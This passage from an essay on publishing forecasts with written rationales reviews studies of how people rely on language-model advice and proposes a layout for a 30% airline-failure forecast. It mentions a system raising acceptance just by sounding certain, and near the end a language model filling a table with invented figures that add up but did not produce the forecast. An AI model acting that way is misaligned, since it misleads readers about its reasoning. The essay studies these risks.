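If the space were divided in proportion to the forecast, a 5% forecast would stay at 5%, because that outcome would get 5% of the added support and the alternative would get 95%. But in a 400-word rationale, the less likely outcome would get 20 words, which is hardly enough to explain how an unfamiliar disaster could happen or what early signs to look for.

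## Should the story be dropped, delayed or shown beside other figures?

Publishing the 30% with no story would stop readers from counting the story twice, but it would also stop them from checking the forecast or knowing when to change their minds. For someone who has to act on the forecast, it is probably better to give the number and the base rate first, then the reasons. The evidence for this is indirect, since most of the relevant experiments used quiz questions, shopping or inflation charts.

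### The number alone

Readers who see only a number have no reasoning to check. They can't tell from the 30% whether the forecaster misread the airline's accounts. An airport manager also can't learn from it which news to watch for, and a government can't learn whether a bridging loan would save the airline.

Schwarz and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* that forecasters' reasons and models are often worth more than their final numbers, and that most of this value is lost. They work at FutureSearch, which sells forecasts with written reasons, so they have a stake in the argument. They want every forecast to list its key facts with links to primary sources, and ideally to include a model whose figures readers can change. A reader who thinks the forecaster overestimated the chance that the lender will refuse could lower that figure and see how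 the 30% changes.

Forecasting tournaments discourage this work, because contestants face dozens of questions and gain little from explaining any one of them. Schwarz used to host talks by top forecasters, and some spent longer preparing a talk than they would on a typical tournament question with a large prize.

The essay also recommends that people who disagree write the explanation together. When Scott Alexander ran a contest of this kind in 2019, four of eight pairs with opposing views reached a shared conclusion. Schwarz and colleagues expect a text that persuaded both its writers to persuade the public too. Such a text should at least be less one-sided, but it can persuade the public without making anyone's estimates more accurate.

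One commenter on the essay defended bare numbers, arguing that people use weather forecasts without knowing how they were produced because the forecasts have a good record. The commenter added that numbers let readers see when opinion has shifted and where two forecasters disagree enough to be worth questioning. Schwarz answered that a campaign deciding where to advertise needs a model of how people vote, not just the odds of winning. He also asked why Google DeepMind had hired forecasters from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, when it already had Metaculus forecasts on the same topics and its own internal prediction market.

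A commenter from FutureSearch pointed out that reasons help when someone has to combine forecasts. Suppose two forecasters both start from the 20% base rate and end at 30%. The right combined estimate depends on their reasons, which can't be worked out from the two numbers. It should stay at 30% if both are worried about the loan, but rise to about 42% if one is worried about the loan and the other about an unrelated safety inspection, because then both pieces of evidence count.

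### Do people ignore a bare probability?

Schwarz says that senior people often glance at a forecaster's record, nod, and ask how they are supposed to use the number. The essay also cites a study of an internal prediction market that US intelligence agencies ran from 2010 to 2020. The market drew about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, and these were more accurate than the predictions in ordinary intelligence reports. But one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited the market's forecasts.

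Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 national security professionals about obstacles to using probabilistic forecasts for *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*. Fourteen mentioned a lack of interest in probabilities, and 15 mentioned bureaucratic obstacles, such as analysts having no career reason to use the forecasts. Only two mentioned a lack of transparency, the problem a rationale would most directly solve.

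The interviews support the claim that officials ignore bare probabilities more strongly than they support the claim that adding reasons would change this. One interviewee said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the logic behind it. But another said that most important decisions don't depend on whether a chance is 20% or 40%, and the interviewees who mentioned a lack of interest mostly wanted a senior official to champion the forecasts.

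Samotin and colleagues also asked what should appear beside a crowd's forecast in a report. Most answers were about method, such as how the system worked and who took part. One person wanted the forecasters' track record, and a few wanted the evidence or the reasons. A sentence about how often the forecaster's 30% events have happened might therefore increase an official's trust as much as four paragraphs about the airline, and it gives the official nothing to count twice.

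The case for keeping the number is stronger than the case for keeping the story. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recommended that intelligence agencies use explicit percentages and give context for combined forecasts. A story with no number is at least as open to interpretation as a phrase like "a distinct possibility", which Philip Tetlock warns can mean anything from 20% to 80% (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

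Some commenters doubted that machine-written reasons would persuade anyone. If officials ask for reasons because they don't trust the numbers, they may distrust a language model's rationale too. Another commenter, who works in drug development, argued that the integrity of a rationale matters more than its length. A reviewer should check whether the evidence established each important claim or merely suggested it, before anyone knows the outcome, so that a lucky guess isn't mistaken for good reasoning.

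### Asking for the reader's own estimate first

Explaining a win in a football match swayed people less if they had already formed an impression of the match. A website could try to protect readers in the same way by asking for their own estimate before showing them anything.

An unplanned analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* gives some idea of who would benefit from answering first. People solved reasoning problems, rated their confidence, and then saw an AI system's answer. In the 206 cases where the two answers differed, people who were least confident switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time, and those who were most confident switched 36% of the time. The pattern held after allowing for whether the person and the AI had been right. But only 27 people took part, and all of them answered first, so the analysis can't show that doing so made anyone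 more resistant. The analysis also suggests that answering first would give the least protection to a newcomer to the airline industry, who would be unsure of any estimate.

In an experiment in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), people also answered before seeing a language model's advice. Those who then saw ordinary advice still switched to a wrong answer 56% of the time when the model recommended one.

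Asking people to reflect on their own confidence doesn't seem to help much either. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), it did not make them noticeably better at telling when to follow an AI system. Seeing the system's confidence did help them follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

An early estimate can also do harm. Suppose a reader guesses that the airline has a 60% chance of failing, then sees the calibrated forecast of 30% and moves halfway towards it, as Stradi and Verdickt's investors did on average. The reader ends at 45%, almost as far from 30% as the reader who counted the story twice and ended at 46%.

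It might be better to show the 30% first, ask for the reader's estimate, and only then show the story. A reader whose estimate rose from 30% to 46% could see how much the story had changed it, and ask whether the story contained anything the forecaster hadn't known. This order appears to be untested.

### Hiding the story, and softening it

*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested both when a machine-written rationale appeared and how certain it sounded. The 68 participants each saw a language model's answers to six factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and accepted or rejected them. One group saw the rationale with the answer, a second saw it after a short delay, and a third had to click a button to see it. Some rationales ended with a sentence saying the model was certain of its reasoning, some with one saying it was unsure, and some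 with neither.

| Version | Answers accepted | Confidence in the decision (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale shown at once | 89% | 5.7 |
| Shown after a delay | 95% | 5.6 |
| Shown on request | 88% | 5.6 |
| Says it is certain | 96% | 6.0 |
| No statement of certainty | 91% | 5.6 |
| Says it is unsure | 84% | 5.3 |

The wording made a significant difference, but the timing didn't. The experiment was much better at detecting an effect of wording, because every participant saw all three wordings but only one kind of timing, which left about 23 people in each timing group. The delay was also brief, and someone who reads the story a day after settling on an estimate might react differently. Since everyone could see a rationale, the results don't show what would happen without one.

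The effect of the wording is a little worrying, because the added sentence contained no information about Miami. A system could get people to accept its answers more often just by expressing confidence. Expressing doubt makes people accept answers less often, which helps only if those answers are more likely to be wrong. In the Miami example, the answer was right even when the rationale put the city in California, so anyone who rejected the answer because of the rationale made a mistake. People could also wrongly reject a sound 30% forecast because its explanation is clumsy.

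Doubt is harder to interpret when the answer is a probability. "I am not sure about this" could mean that the airline's future is uncertain, which the 30% already expresses, or that the 30% itself may be wrong. Either way, the reader doesn't learn whether to adjust the forecast up or down. A reader who stops trusting the forecast will probably fall back on their own guess, which may be worse. Tentative wording made no significant difference to the forecasts in Gönül and colleagues' share-price experiment. Giving a range for the forecast, or saying which facts it depends on most, would be more useful.

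### The base rate before the case

The order in which people read things can matter more than a short delay does. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people the Amazon pages of a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some garbage bags. After reading the description, people saw an AI summary of customer reviews and the reviews themselves, in one order or the other, and rated the product at each stage. The researchers reversed the meaning of some summaries, so that praise for the camera's fast autofocus became a complaint that it was slow.

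The AI summary influenced people more when they read it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either order. When the two disagreed, people sided more with the reviews. They said the reviews were more helpful, and often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them.

One explanation is that people hold on to their first impressions. Another is that someone who has just read the reviews learns little from a summary that agrees with them and is right to ignore it. Either would be a reason to put the machine-written story last. But there is no correct opinion of a dog leash, so the experiment can't show which order made people more accurate.

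For the airline, the page could first show that 20% of airlines in similar trouble stopped flying within a year, and that the forecaster raised the estimate to 30% because of the fuel bill and the loan. Readers who then see the fuel bill and the loan in the story have some reason not to count them twice.

Nobody appears to have tested this layout on readers of forecasts. Colombo and colleagues' students neglected a starting frequency they had been shown, which suggests that printing the base rate isn't enough without a sentence connecting it to the forecast. Some readers might also average the two figures and settle on 25%, but that would add only 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. The connecting sentence would also have to be true. If the 30% came from averaging five runs and then recalibrating the result, no single forecaster went from 20% to 30% because of a loan, so the page shouldn't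 suggest that one did.

### Warnings and sources

Bo and colleagues tested three ways of making people more careful with advice from GPT-4o. One group's advice ended with a reminder that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Another group saw the model's low-confidence words highlighted in red. A third group got the reasoning but had to work out the final answer themselves. A control group got ordinary advice. About 400 people answered two hard logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time.

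The table shows how often people took the advice on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer.

| Kind of advice | Followed it when right | Followed it when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

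All three changes made people follow wrong advice less often, but leaving out the answer and highlighting also seemed to make them follow right advice less often. Only the reminder significantly improved discernment (p = 0.04), which Bo and colleagues measured as the ratio between the two rates.

That result needs replicating, because it was the only significant improvement among 12 comparisons of this kind. None of the changes improved discernment on the jars, which are closer to a forecast because the answer is a number. When people had to do the last step of the jar calculation themselves, many ignored the advice, and only 67% moved towards a helpful estimate at all, compared with 91% in the control group. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may stop noticing a disclaimer they see every day.

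People already knew that the advice came from ChatGPT, and the reminder added only an instruction to check it. Stradi and Verdickt's investors moved almost as far towards a forecast from an AI model as towards one from human analysts, so a label reading "written by AI" may not make readers much more cautious. A more specific label might work better, such as "A language model wrote this explanation after another system had produced the number." Readers would then know not to trust the 30% more because the story is convincing, or less because it contains a mistake.

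Telling readers to verify something helps only if they can. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations stopped people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions only when the explanations made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Participants in the study by Sun and colleagues asked for separate steps so that they could see where the reasoning went wrong. Links to sources, which helped in Kim and colleagues' experiment, can also make checking easier.

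Sources protect readers from false facts but don't stop them from counting true facts twice. A reader who follows the link, sees that the loan does expire in August, and feels reassured about the whole story may be more inclined to raise their estimate above 30%, even though the forecaster already knew about the loan.

### Charts of uncertainty

Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024 and recommended that it stop publishing fan charts. These show a forecast as a line surrounded by shaded bands that widen further into the future. The Bank has since published experiments on fan charts by its own staff and outside economists.

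In the first part of *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026), 300 members of the British public and 75 experts looked at invented inflation forecasts in several formats. The table gives estimates for the public.

| Display | Identified the most likely value | Gave the right chance that inflation would fall in a certain range |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | 80% | The chart doesn't show it |
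| Fan chart | 79% | 50% |
| Line with one wide range | 81% | 17% |
| Dots, one for each forecaster | 78% | The chart doesn't show it |
| Box plot | 74% | 42% |
| Speedometer dial | 86% | 42% |

The public found the single line easiest to understand, but half of them thought it showed little uncertainty, when it gives no information about uncertainty. Fan charts ranked second for ease, and people did best on the probability question with them. People liked the speedometer least.

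The result for dots suggests that plotting several runs of an AI forecaster this way, such as the five in the earlier airline example, could mislead readers. Dots show how far forecasters disagree, but many people read them as showing how uncertain the outcome is. More than three quarters of the public gave a definite probability even though the chart didn't contain one.

The second part tested what happens when a forecast turns out wrong. McMahon and colleagues describe a sample of 1,600 people, but they analysed 1,598 responses and each person did the task twice, which suggests about 800 people took part. Participants forecast inflation, saw a central bank's forecast as either a line or a fan chart, and could then revise their own. The share of their forecasts for the final year that were within half a percentage point of the bank's rose from 65% to 90%. Participants then saw inflation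 miss the bank's forecast, and the share fell back to 65%.

Before inflation missed the bank's forecast, people who had seen the single line were 0.03 percentage points closer to that forecast than people who had seen the fan chart. After a large upward miss that took inflation away from where the bank expected it to go, people who had seen the fan chart were 0.25 points closer. The difference was no longer clear once the bank published a new forecast.

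Fan charts did little to make people realise how uncertain inflation was. McMahon and colleagues asked people for a range that would almost certainly contain the true figure. This should have been around three or four times as wide as the range that covered the middle half of past inflation, but most people gave one narrower than that middle range. Seeing a fan chart widened people's ranges by only about 6% of the middle range's width, and seeing a version with wider bands widened them by about 10%.

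These experiments are more relevant than quiz questions because people saw forecasts, though the figures were invented. But nobody in them read a story, and understanding a chart is different from resisting a story. The reader who went from 30% to 46% had understood the 30% and used it as the starting point. A clearer display would have made that starting point more accurate without affecting the adjustment that followed. Testing whether a display protects people from a story would require showing the story with each display and measuring how much people's estimates change.

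Fan charts also don't suit a yes-or-no event, because the 30% already describes the uncertainty. A picture of ten airlines with three on the ground would suit it better, and might help readers who take 30% to mean "it won't happen".

### One forecast, laid out two ways

Suppose a website wants to publish the 30% forecast for the airline. The first version puts a one-sided story under the number:

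> **Chance that the airline stops flying this year: 30%**
>
> Fuel prices climb in early summer, and the airline spends the last of its cash to keep flying. In August its main lender declines to renew the loan. A rival that had been discussing a purchase looks at the accounts and ends the talks. Passengers hear the news and stop booking. By October the regulator has withdrawn the airline's licence.

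The second version uses the same forecast:

> **Chance that the airline stops flying this year: 30%**
>
> Of airlines in similar trouble, 20% stopped flying within a year. This forecast is higher because it already accounts for the fuel bill and a loan that expires in August.
>
> | What could happen | Chance |
> |---|---|
> | The lender refuses to renew, and the airline stops flying | 24% |
> | The lender renews, but the airline stops flying for another reason | 6% |
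> | The lender renews, and the airline keeps flying | 54% |
> | The lender refuses, but a buyer or the government steps in | 16% |
>
> The forecast falls to 10% if the lender renews and rises to 60% if it refuses.
>
> **Sources:** the airline's latest accounts; the lender's statement on the loan; the list of past cases.

The figures in the second version have to agree with one another. The first two rows add up to 30%, and all four add up to 100%. The lender renews in 60 of 100 cases, and the airline fails in 6 of those 60, or 10%. A reader who hears in August that the lender has renewed can therefore revise the forecast to 10%. A reader of the first version would know only that one step in the story didn't happen.

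None of this shows that people would judge the risk better with the second version. The evidence for its parts is uneven:

| Element | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast as a number | Tested on forecasts of quantities | People moved towards the central bank's inflation forecast (McMahon and colleagues) |
| A one-sided story | Tested on forecasts of sales | People's forecasts differed with the direction of the scenario (Önkal and colleagues) |
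| The base rate before the reasons | Untested | A machine-written summary had less influence when it came second, in shopping (Wang and colleagues) |
| "The 30% already takes both into account" | Untested | None |
| Paths each way, with probabilities | Untested in this form | Pairs of scenarios without probabilities made sales forecasts worse (Goodwin and colleagues) |
| What would change the forecast | Tested on forecasts in a related form | Examples of what would have changed a prediction brought no significant improvement (Fahse) |
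| Links to sources | Tested elsewhere | People relied less on wrong answers to factual questions (Kim and colleagues) |

The result for pairs of scenarios is the most discouraging, because Goodwin and colleagues' students focused on whichever story matched the latest figure. Probabilities might prevent this by showing how much weight each path deserves. But they could also make guesses look like measurements, which was Lunt's complaint about the research behind *AI 2027*. Nobody can know that the first path has a 24% chance rather than 20% or 28%, so the website might do better to round the figures and say who estimated them.

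A language model could also fill in the table after another system had settled on 30%, choosing four figures that played no part in the forecast but add up correctly, so a reader who checked the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. The website could test the figures by asking the forecasting system separately how likely the lender is to renew, and how likely the airline is to fail in each case. If those answers combined to give 45% instead of 30%, the table would not accurately explain the forecast.
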